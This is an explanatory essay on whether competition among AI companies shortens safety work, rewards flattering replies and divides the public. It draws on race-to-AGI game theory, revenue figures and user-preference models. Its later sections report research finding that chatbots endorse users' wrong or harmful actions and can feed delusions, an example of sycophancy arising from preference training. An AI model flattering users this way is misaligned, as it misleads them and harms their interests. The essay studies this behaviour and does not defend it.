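# Whether competition pushes AI development toward short-term and divisive outcomes

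## What the claim says and what it would take to show it

Several companies now develop general-purpose AI systems, and they compete for users, business customers, investors' money and the lead in capability. Critics claim that this competition makes companies rush out systems they have not tested properly, build products that please people at first but harm them later, and end up setting people against one another, as many believe social media did. Defenders of competition reply that it corrects these faults, because buyers pay for systems that work and leave suppliers whose systems fail.

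The critics' claim combines three statements, any of which could be true while the others are false. The safety claim is that rivalry shortens the time developers spend making their systems safe. The satisfaction claim is that rivalry rewards what pleases users immediately over what benefits them in the long run. The division claim is that rivalry divides the public. A company might rush its safety tests and still sell a useful product that doesn't flatter its users, or it might test for a year and then release one that does.

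### The three claims and their terms

Much of the argument concerns the time horizon, meaning how far into the future consequences affect a company's decisions or a model's training signal. For a single reply, the horizon is seconds, because a person who rates an answer on first reading rewards advice that sounds good, even if it goes wrong a month later. For releases, the horizon is the time between one model and its successor. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, earns more than 80% of its revenue from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), so an extra half-year of testing would put most of its sales at risk.

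It is harder to tell whether investors think short-term or long-term. Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, are both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes pressure on them to keep offering better models to justify those prices. But Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, so anyone who pays such a price for it is counting on profits many years away. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies file before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the long-term benefit of humanity.

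The safety claim rests on the idea of a collective-action problem, in which each party does best by acting one way, though all would be better off if all acted otherwise. Connor Martin, an analyst quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, sees Anthropic and OpenAI in this position because neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Externalities make the problem worse. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, such as the harm to patients when criminals attack a hospital with an AI tool the hospital never bought. A developer that ignores such costs will spend too little on preventing them. Fragmentation of the industry into many uncoordinated developers adds to the difficulty, since a dozen companies will find it harder than two to agree on a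 common safety test.

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn base the safety claim on a theoretical model of a race, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In the model, each firm devotes a smaller share of its resources to safety when more firms compete. According to Mills, President Trump and others expect AI to turn out safe and point to the civil or criminal liability of companies that sell unsafe products.

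The satisfaction claim depends on what companies measure. Engagement is measured use of a product, such as clicks, replies, time spent and return visits. It records revealed preferences, which are what people's behaviour suggests they want. These can differ from stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked. For example, someone may talk to a companion chatbot until two every morning and tell a survey that they would like to stop at midnight. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* supports a version of the satisfaction claim, limited to products that carry advertising. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) rejects the claim for the company's own product, stating that OpenAI does not optimise for time spent and puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

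Preference training can also introduce a short horizon. It adjusts a model to give more of the replies that human or automated raters prefer. The developer usually shows raters two replies to the same request and records which one they choose. It then uses many such choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each reply a score *r* so that the probability of a rater choosing reply A over reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% if A scores one point higher. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that score highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. The formula does not include what happens to the user afterwards. If raters like being agreed with, replies that agree with them score well. This is one route to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the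 user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Developers can lengthen the horizon by having raters check facts, or by asking users weeks later whether the advice worked, but such ratings cost more and take longer to collect.

In the division claim, fragmentation means the splitting of a public into hostile camps that believe different facts, as when two groups of voters cannot agree on who won an election. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people in the opposing political camp, rather than disagreement over policy. For example, a parent might be unhappy to see a daughter marry a supporter of the other party, even if both families want the same tax rate. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, argues that competition for attention drove social media towards outrage and warns that AI companies may repeat the pattern. A commentator in Asia Times fears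 that hidden algorithmic choices will give people different versions of reality, but wants more AI systems to compete, to keep any one set of companies from controlling what people learn and how they understand it.

### How AI companies earn money

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of revenue: consumer subscriptions, enterprise products, metered model access for software developers, and advertising.

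A subscriber pays a flat monthly fee however much they use the product. On a tier without advertising, each extra conversation uses computing power that the company has to pay for and brings in no extra revenue, so the company has no direct reason to prolong it. The company makes money when subscribers renew. Real help can persuade someone to renew, and so can attachment to a chatbot that always takes their side.

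Business customers often pay for the amount they use. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that usage-based sales supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and that more than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million over the twelve months to September. Customers of that size can check whether the model finished the job, and because much of this revenue comes without a long-term commitment, they can take the work elsewhere. Both should reward reliability. But charging by use also means that a developer earns more when its model takes twenty steps over a task than when it takes five, unless the buyer watches the bill.

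Advertisers pay to reach people, so a company that sells advertising has reason to want more of its users' time. Anthropic, which sells no advertising, gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertisers would look into stress, habits and surroundings, while one with advertisers would also have to consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something. Anthropic adds that even advertisements kept apart from the replies would give a company reason to increase time spent and return visits, though the most useful conversation may be short. OpenAI shows advertisements only on its free tier and on Go, a subscription that launched in the United States at $8 a month, and has promised that they will not influence ChatGPT's answers. The two companies are competitors describing themselves favorably, and neither supports its account with a measurement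 of how advertising affects a model's replies.

Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's business. It was bringing in $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion after a spike on Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Both are annualised rates, which scale up a short recent period to a full year, and the higher one may not last. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports total revenue of $10 billion for that quarter, so the pre-holiday advertising rate was about a twentieth of the whole. More than half of OpenAI's revenue now comes from business customers, its president Greg Brockman said in November, according to 吕 (2026), *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*, in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. Social media companies built their businesses almost wholly on advertising,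 so the comparison with them fits the free tiers of chatbots much better than it fits the rest of the industry. That could change, as ChatGPT went from 20,000 advertisers in late August to more than 100,000 by October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

Investors have so far supplied more money than any of these customers. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to figures in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Its revenue since commercial sales began in 2023 was about $21 billion.

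### The market in late 2026

The leading American frontier developers, companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Their ranking depends on the measure. More than a billion people use OpenAI's ChatGPT every week. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 36.6% of American internet users will use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% will use Google's Gemini and 5.4% will use Anthropic's Claude. But Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI in revenue. It took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, against OpenAI's $10 billion. The companies are in effect competing for both the public's attention and employers' budgets, and a finding about competition for attention may not hold for competition for budgets.

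Companies' positions in the business market can shift within months. OpenAI trailed Anthropic in that market in the first half of 2026, but after a series of new products, its business sales overtook its consumer sales in the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% that quarter, after more than doubling in the quarter before. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude releases and to a strong model from OpenAI. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to the competition because they can be cheaper and some buyers think they are safer. These companies clearly compete, and the dispute is over the effects of that competition.

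### Telling competition apart from other causes

To blame competition for harm a company does, one has to show that the harm would be smaller if the company had fewer or weaker rivals. Showing that the company has rivals and does harm is not enough, because at least three other things could cause the same behaviour.

Advertising is another possible cause. A monopolist funded by advertising would also want people to stay longer, and Anthropic's argument about the sleepless user would hold just as well if ChatGPT were the only chatbot. O'Reilly's *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* similarly traces a class of AI risks to the way a company profits from its model and treats monopoly as only part of the problem. OpenAI's tiers offer a rough way to separate the effects of advertising and competition. Free and paying users can both leave for the same rival products, so if ChatGPT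 grew more flattering for free users alone, advertising would be the likelier cause, though the two groups differ in other ways as well. But competition may have led OpenAI to introduce advertising, since OpenAI wants the revenue partly to cover its AI costs, and a race for capability raises those costs. Competition would then cause the harm indirectly, through advertising, and a rule against advertisements could remove the harm while leaving the competition in place.

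Developers also have reasons to hurry that do not involve competitors. Anthropic has signed one equipment lease that commits it to about $125.2 billion in rent over five years, and its infrastructure contracts can oblige it to pay for capacity it does not use. A company with bills like these wants to sell products soon, even if it has no rivals. Some objections to AI development also apply without rivalry. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Mills that he does not believe developers can scale AI safely, an objection that would apply equally to a single company. Good evidence for the safety claim would therefore show that a rival influenced a developer's decision. For example, a developer might cut a test short because a competitor was about to launch, or keep to a slower schedule while its lead was comfortable and abandon it when the lead shrank.

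Users' own tastes also matter, since even a monopolist has reason to supply flattery if people like it. Competition adds to the harm only if a company that makes its chatbot less flattering loses users to one that does not. Showing this takes records of who switched and why, and some way of telling whether users regret their choice. It also takes time, because figures from the first weeks cannot reveal an effect that builds up over a year. In March 2026, for example, less than two months after the first advertisements appeared, OpenAI reported in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that they had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them.

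The division claim needs one more comparison. Chatbots would have to raise affective polarisation above the level that people's other sources of news and conversation would have produced, and raise it more where several companies compete than where one dominates. Experiments on social media feeds can provide evidence about the effect of a product's design, but they typically change what one company's users see without changing the number of companies.

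Defenders of competition who credit it with making AI systems more reliable likewise have to show that developers improved them because buyers could leave, and not because of a law, a lawsuit or the engineers' own standards. Anthropic's dependence on models less than six months old is consistent with both views. When buyers move quickly to a better model, careless suppliers lose business, but so do careful ones that take another six months to test. Which happens more often depends on whether buyers moved for reliability or for new abilities, and revenue figures do not record that.

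## The argument that racing leaves too little time for safety

Mathematical models of an AI race show what has to be true for rivalry to crowd out safety. Most concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could replace human thinking on most or all economically important tasks, and assume that building AGI in a hurry makes a catastrophe more likely. Solving them means finding a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no developer could do better by changing its own plan while the others keep theirs. The percentages in these models follow from the assumptions, so they show how a race works but do not forecast how the present one will end.

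### The first race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions make a team less competitive. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working system is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

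A team that slightly reduces its safety is more likely to win, but it also takes on more risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. If nobody knows anyone's capability, each of n teams would have won anyway one time in n, so a team with more rivals has less to lose by reducing safety. The two effects balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. Here e is the enmity between teams, and µ is how much ability counts relative to corner-cutting. When µ and e both equal 1, disaster follows half the time with two teams and 80% of the time with five. Less enmity or a higher µ lowers the risk.

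With the same parameter values, the risk for two teams rises from 50% to 67% once each team knows its own capability. The risk is also 67% if both teams know each other's capability as well. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind takes only as many precautions as its lead allows.

Adding teams does not always increase the danger, though. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are many teams. At e = 0.5 and µ = 6, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 2% chance of disaster with two teams and about 0.5% with five.

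Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, objected that in this model the developer with even the slightest lead is certain to win. They added chance to the outcome and found that races are usually safer when a small lead matters less. In such races, public knowledge of capabilities can reduce the risk, because developers who are far apart have little reason to skimp on safety. The risk rose when they also let the losers' systems cause disasters, partly because each developer relies on the others' precautions. That version is closer to the real industry, where the companies in second and third place also release their systems.

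### Splitting resources among more firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, replaced the teams with firms that have limited resources. The firms believe that being first is enormously valuable, and a system built unsafely may cause a catastrophe ("doom"). Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival.

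Suppose five firms, instead of two, share the industry's fixed stock of chips and researchers. A firm benefits from its safety work only if its system wins, which now happens less often. Working faster still lets it win races that rivals would otherwise have won, and with more rivals there are more of those races. Each firm therefore shifts a larger share of its resources to speed. Because the total stock is fixed, the industry as a whole gets faster and devotes less to safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

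Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size, but that firms race even when it is larger. Dziuda explains why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026). A catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose, using invented numbers, that safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, that every firm loses 300 in a catastrophe, and that any firm's system is 70% likely to be safe. Winning then has an expected value of 70 − 90 = −20, compared with −90 for losing to a rival. The firm would rather nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, it wants to be the one. Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda think this helps to explain why heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending billions on the technology, and why they may sincerely want rules that bind their rivals as well.

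Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It lowers the risk of doom if the market is smaller than the critical size, because winning is then worth protecting and firms can put some of the extra resources into safety. In a larger market, it raises the risk. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the risk if only a few firms are racing. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

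### A simplified illustration

A much simpler example than the one Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study shows where results of this kind come from. Take n companies with equal budgets. Each puts a share x of its budget into speed and the remaining 1 − x into safety. A company's chance of winning is its share of all the speed in the industry, and the winner's system is safe with probability 1 − x. Only a safe win pays, and it pays V. If the other companies' speed adds up to Y, one company expects to earn

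V × (1 − x) × x / (x + Y).

This is highest where its slope is zero, which happens when x² + 2Yx − Y = 0. The companies are identical, so in equilibrium they all choose the same x, and Y = (n − 1)x. Putting that in and dividing by x leaves (2n − 1)x = n − 1, so

x = (n − 1) / (2n − 1).

The winner's system is unsafe with probability x, so x is also the chance of disaster. It is 33% with two companies, 40% with three and 44% with five, and it stays below 50% however many join. Most of the danger therefore comes from the first rival, and merging five companies into three would lower the chance of disaster by only four percentage points. The formula gives zero for a single company because, in this example, a company without rivals loses nothing by delaying. A real monopolist with investors and equipment leases would still hurry somewhat.

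The companies face a collective-action problem. If there are two, each expects to earn a third of V. If both cut their spending on speed to 10% of their budgets, each would expect to earn 45% of V, but either could then raise its expected earnings further by spending more on speed.

One company can improve the outcome for both by promising to spend less on speed, if its rival believes the promise. Suppose it commits to spending 28% of its budget on speed instead of 33%. The rival then does best by spending about 32%, because its competitor is slower. The chance of disaster falls from 33% to 30%, and both companies expect to earn more, with the larger gain going to the rival. The improvement in this simple example is small. UChicago Harris reports the same result from the full model, in which a firm that convincingly commits to caution slows its competitors and can leave everyone better off.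 If the rival in the simple example doubts the promise and doesn't change its own spending, the chance of disaster still falls to 31%, but the cautious company expects to earn slightly less than if it had promised nothing.

Liability has a stronger effect. If a company whose system causes a disaster must pay a penalty L, its expected earnings become [V(1 − x) − Lx] × x / (x + Y), and the same steps give

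x = V / (V + L) × (n − 1) / (2n − 1).

A penalty of L multiplies the earlier risk by V/(V + L). If L equals V, the risk halves, to 17% with two companies and 22% with five. The companies' expected earnings stay the same, because the extra safe wins bring in exactly as much as the penalties cost them. But a company can't pay more than it has. If its assets are worth a tenth of V, the largest penalty it can pay is V/10, which only lowers the risk with two companies from 33% to 30%.

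### Whether the size of the disaster deters anyone

A loss that falls on everyone may deter no one, according to Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan starts from the theory of real options, which treats an irreversible investment as a choice that a firm can make now or put off. Uncertainty normally makes it worth waiting. In Tan's model two players, such as the United States and China, each decide whether to deploy an AGI worth V at a cost of I. It is safe with probability π, which rises with time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. The player that deploys first, the leader, expects

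(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower expects

SπV − (1 − π)D,

where S is the share of the prize left for the follower.

The expected loss (1 − π)D appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better than following once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But a leader breaks even only when V reaches (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the gap between these two values the suicide region, because players there deploy a system even though they expect a net loss. For example, if I is 10, π is 0.8, S is zero and D is 200, the players deploy once AGI is worth more than 12.5, but they break even only at 62.5. If D doubles to 400, the break-even value rises to 112.5, but the players still deploy above 12.5. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that holds its fire can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger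 deterrent.

Tan concludes that a smaller disaster, such as an AI trading system setting off a financial crash, would not stop the race. It might persuade the players that D is larger than they had thought, but D no longer affects their decision. The disaster could even speed up the race if each player believes it is more careful than its rival, because leading would then also prevent the more dangerous player from deploying. That benefit is worth D times the difference in safety. In the example with D at 200, a player that rates its own system 80% safe and its rival's 78% safe deploys at 7.5 instead of 12.5.

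Tan accepts that an accident would help if it led governments to change the payoffs. They could make the leader post collateral and forfeit it if it deployed without a safety certificate, or they could guarantee the follower a share of the prize. To restore the level of deployment that is best for both players together, the collateral would have to equal 2D, which nobody could post against a global catastrophe. Achieving the same result by sharing the prize would require giving the follower 44% in the example.

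The claim about smaller disasters is weaker than the algebra suggests. An accident would probably also lower the players' estimate of π, which does not cancel. If they had thought their systems 80% safe and now think 40%, the value at which they deploy doubles from 12.5 to 25. The cancellation also depends on players being able to choose only between leading and following, at a level of safety that neither can change at that moment. In the simplified illustration, companies choose how safe to be, and a shared loss does deter them from taking risks. If every company loses an amount equal to V in a disaster, the risk with two companies falls from 33% to 20%. A penalty of the same size on only the company at fault lowers the risk further, to 17%.

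Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, also find that danger restrains competitors when they can stop. Two firms push the technology forward, and the danger depends on the more advanced of their systems. The danger ends when both have stopped, and each firm then keeps the profits from what it has already built. As long as each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, the race ends at a limited level of technology, and sooner if the technology is more dangerous. Competition still does a great deal of harm. With one set of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative values, their formulas imply a 44% chance of disaster before a firm with no active rival would stop, compared with 78% for two evenly matched firms that race to the upper limit.

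### Shared budgets and single winners

All of these arguments depend on safety work slowing development, which it often does. Chips running safety tests can't train the next model at the same time, and some tests take months no matter how much a company spends on them. But other safety work improves the product. Preference training can make a chatbot more helpful and also teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Emery and colleagues mention an earlier model, by Stafford and others, in which investments in safety and in research progress complement each other. Rushing can also slow a developer down if it causes small accidents that turn the public against the technology.

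The results of the simplified illustration depend heavily on how much safety spending also speeds up development. If a dollar spent on safety adds a fifth as much speed as a dollar spent on speed, the chance of disaster falls from 33% to 17% with two companies, and from 44% to 31% with five. If it adds a third as much, two companies would put their whole budgets into safety. The overlap between safety work and product work can therefore matter more than the number of rivals, but none of the models measures it.

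The size of the winner's prize also affects the risk. If the loser of a two-company race keeps a share S of the prize, the equilibrium in the illustration becomes x = (1 − 2S) / (3 − 4S). If the loser keeps a quarter, the risk falls from 33% to 25%, and if the two companies split the prize evenly, neither has a reason to cut safety. This is the idea behind a windfall clause, a promise by developers to share extreme profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies such a clause in a race based on the model of Armstrong and colleagues, and notes that firms may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster if being first brings no great advantage.

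Companies that are not in first place still earn billions of dollars in revenue today. Tan sets the follower's share near zero because a self-improving AGI could later give its owner an overwhelming lead in research, business and war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning would bring complete domination. Even if Tan is right about AGI, a company that tests its next model for another month risks losing some sales, which is a much weaker reason to cut corners than the near-total loss Tan assumes.

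### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

People who think restraint is hopeless often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that the free world's survival was at stake. On that view, the United States should race whether or not China does.

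Critics reply that the race may be a coordination game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, with each side preferring to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise of restraint needs enforcement because each side gains by breaking it. In a coordination game, each side mainly needs assurance that the other is keeping the promise.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives an exact boundary between a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game. In its model, two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A, the second gets B, and both lose c to the added danger if either accelerates. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability q, which is less than half. A country that accelerates against a cautious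 rival therefore gains (0.5 − q)(A − B) and loses c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and a coordination game if it is smaller. If A is 100, B is 20 and q is 0.25, the gain is 20, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma when c is 10 and a coordination game when c is 30.

They also consider countries that decide each year whether to rush, without knowing when AGI will arrive. These countries can sustain restraint more easily if AGI is unlikely in any one year and steady development earns more in the meantime than rushing does.

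*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, finds a similar threshold using different payoffs. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get zero. A side that builds it alone causes doom with probability p, losing D, and otherwise wins W. Building while the rival pauses is therefore worth (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative when p exceeds W/(W + D). Above that threshold, the race becomes a coordination game. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more.

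These ratios are more realistic for people than for companies. A company can lose only what it owns, which is probably worth less than the prize for winning a race to AGI. If its directors counted only the shareholders' money, D would be smaller than W, and the chance of doom would have to exceed 50% before they preferred to pause alongside a rival. So whether the race between companies is a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on whether their leaders count harm to themselves and to everyone else.

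Statements by some of those leaders suggest that they do. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would back a pause if all his rivals were certain to join. He said, "I think so." A player in a prisoner's dilemma would want to keep going even if everyone else stopped. Amodei said that he would prefer such a pause and that it would be better for the world. His statement fits either game, because players in a prisoner's dilemma would also rather that everyone stopped than that everyone kept going. Neither statement binds the speaker's company, so both are weak evidence of what the companies would do.

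Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before the race begins, whereas now each side has to take the other's acceleration for granted. The two models conflict less than this suggests, because in both, as in the essay's coordination game, racing is the best response to a rival that races. They differ on whether the rival would keep racing if it were sure the other side had stopped. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that each side partly controls whether its rival races, because racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

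How bad it is to lose does not affect the essay's boundary, because a side can only lose if its rival builds. But it does affect how sure a side must be that its rival will pause. Suppose the chance of doom is 20%, and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should pause when it is more than 44% sure that its rival will pause. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be more than 71% sure. Someone who dreads a Chinese victory can therefore accept that the race is a coordination game and still refuse to stop first.

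The most dangerous outcomes in Fudenberg and Koh come from the same lack of assurance. If firms learn only after a long delay that a rival has stopped, both may go on racing until disaster is certain, although each would stop if it knew the other had. The same thing happens if each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be the kind that never stops. With more trust, both firms could stop immediately, but they could also race endlessly. Some coordination is guaranteed only when trust is high. Faster detection usually helps, because a firm that stops first can expect its rival to notice and follow. But it also tempts each firm to keep going a little longer until it has seen the other stop.

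## The argument that competing for users rewards immediate satisfaction

The argument about immediate satisfaction concerns what companies' chatbots tell people, whereas a race to AGI pressures companies to work faster. Critics add that companies may never find out when a popular reply has done harm.

### How delayed harm goes unrecorded

Suppose a man has fallen out with his sister over their mother's care, and he asks two chatbots whether he should apologise. One tells him he did nothing wrong, and the other points out that he left his sister with most of the work. He tries both for a few evenings and keeps the one that makes him feel better.

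The company that wins him as a user records a thumbs-up and a return visit the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company tests a new version of a model on a small number of users before releasing it, and looks at their ratings, their choices between side-by-side replies, and their patterns of use. OpenAI has also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. A version that sides with people like this man can therefore earn more reward in training and do better in the test that helps decide its release.

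If his sister stops speaking to him a year later, none of those records changes. He may not connect the rift with the chatbot. If he does and cancels his subscription, the company won't know why, and by then it will probably have replaced the model that advised him.

Competition also shortens the time between releases, so developers can't wait a year to see how a model's advice turned out. But the argument holds only if people prefer replies that harm them and choose between products on that basis.

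### More use with less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the trouble with revealed preferences with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone takes it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed more.

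Their model describes a person looking through a stream of posts or videos. The person has an impulsive self, which moves on to the next item whenever the last one appealed to it, and a thoughtful self, which decides whether to visit in the first place. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the thoughtful self's wishes as what the person really wants. Each item is worth v to the thoughtful self, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the thoughtful self wants to continue with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but the impulsive self keeps going with probability p each time. The person can then expect to view

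1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

items, and to gain

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In both formulas, the first term covers the items that the person wanted, and the second covers those viewed after wanting to stop.

For example, let v be 2, W be 1 and q be 0.8. The person then wants five items on average and gains five units of benefit from them. Now suppose the company makes its content harder to put down, which raises p, without making it more valuable.

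| Chance of impulsively continuing (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

The length of a visit doubles while the benefit falls to nothing. If p rises any further, the user's thoughtful self expects to lose by visiting and gives up the product. To the company, its keenest users seem to quit suddenly. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p changes, the content that maximises use gives the user no net benefit.

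The company could also have doubled the length of a visit by offering content that stays interesting for longer. With q at 0.9 and p at 0, the person again views ten items but gains ten units of benefit. Visits last equally long in both cases, so a company that records only their length cannot tell them apart. A chatbot might raise q by helping with harder problems, or raise p by ending each reply with a tempting question. In practice, a change often makes content both more valuable and harder to put down, and use and benefit then rise together for a while before they diverge.

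Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants to benefit its users and errs only in treating their behaviour as a record of their wishes. The harm therefore requires neither advertisers nor rivals, and a rival could even reduce it. Their model has a single platform, but W represents the value of whatever else the user could do with the time, which could include using a better product. If W rises from 1 to 1.5 in the example, the longest average visit that a company can reach before the user gives up on the platform falls from ten items to fewer than seven. This protection depends on users foreseeing how long they will stay, which is difficult during a trial of a few days. It also disappears if every rival's product is just as hard to stop using, because switching then gains the user nothing.

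### Alignment myopia

Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of chatbot training in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. They use "alignment myopia" to mean training that treats people's immediate preferences as a guide to what will benefit them over time. They compare the early benefits of chatbots with possible later harms in four areas of life.

| Area | What people gain soon | What they may lose over time |
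|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Faster work, less mental effort, help with skills they lack | Critical thinking, memory, expertise, the chance to learn |
| Relationships | Advice, company, practice for difficult conversations | Social skills, patience with other people |
| Emotions | Comfort at any hour, relief from distress | Resilience, independence from the chatbot |
| Identity and agency | Confidence, a place to talk without judgement | Trust in their own judgement, sense of purpose, in extreme cases a grip on reality |

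The evidence for these harms is uneven, and some of the best is about learning. Denton and colleagues cite research on high-school mathematics in which generative AI without guardrails harmed learning, but they also cite tutoring systems that improved it, so the harm depends on the design. A year-long study of cancer specialists found that they worked faster at first but then gradually lost expertise. A satisfaction rating would miss that kind of delayed harm, though the study covers only one profession.

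In some studies, companion chatbots reduced loneliness, particularly among people who already had some friends, but in others heavy use was associated with withdrawal from people. Several studies of emotional dependence report associations or users' own accounts, so they don't establish whether the chatbot made people dependent or dependent people used it more. Research on delusions has the same weakness. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of how chatbots might feed delusions, cites a finding that conversations tend to continue when a chatbot endorses a user's delusion. Endorsement may keep people talking, but long conversations may also make endorsement more likely.

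The evidence is weakest for effects on society as a whole. For the risk of a polarised and volatile public mood, Denton and colleagues cite a book from 2015, years before ChatGPT existed. They describe the idea that people will contribute less to shared knowledge as speculation by researchers.

Denton and colleagues want developers to train on signals that cover whole conversations, months and years. They acknowledge that such studies are hard to run at scale and that the results are hard to trace to one feature of a model. Measuring over a longer period can also capture the wrong thing. Companies that run recommendation feeds moved from counting clicks to predicting whether users would still be there months later, but people can return for years to something they regret. It is also unclear who should decide what is good for users if their own preferences do not. Denton and colleagues do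 not compare companies with many rivals to those with few, so their argument is about a training method that competition may encourage.

### Whether people prefer a chatbot that flatters them

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that people like advice that may harm them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, they first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

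Cheng and colleagues compared models with human advisers on 3,027 general requests for advice. The humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more often, which appears to mean 48 percentage points. The models were also tested on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about deceptive, illegal or otherwise harmful actions.

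The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a case in which someone asked whether it had been all right to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

These rates exclude replies with no clear position. On the general questions, the typical model gave a clear position in only 885 of 3,027 cases, so endorsements made up a much smaller share of all its replies. The models are also old now, and OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o.

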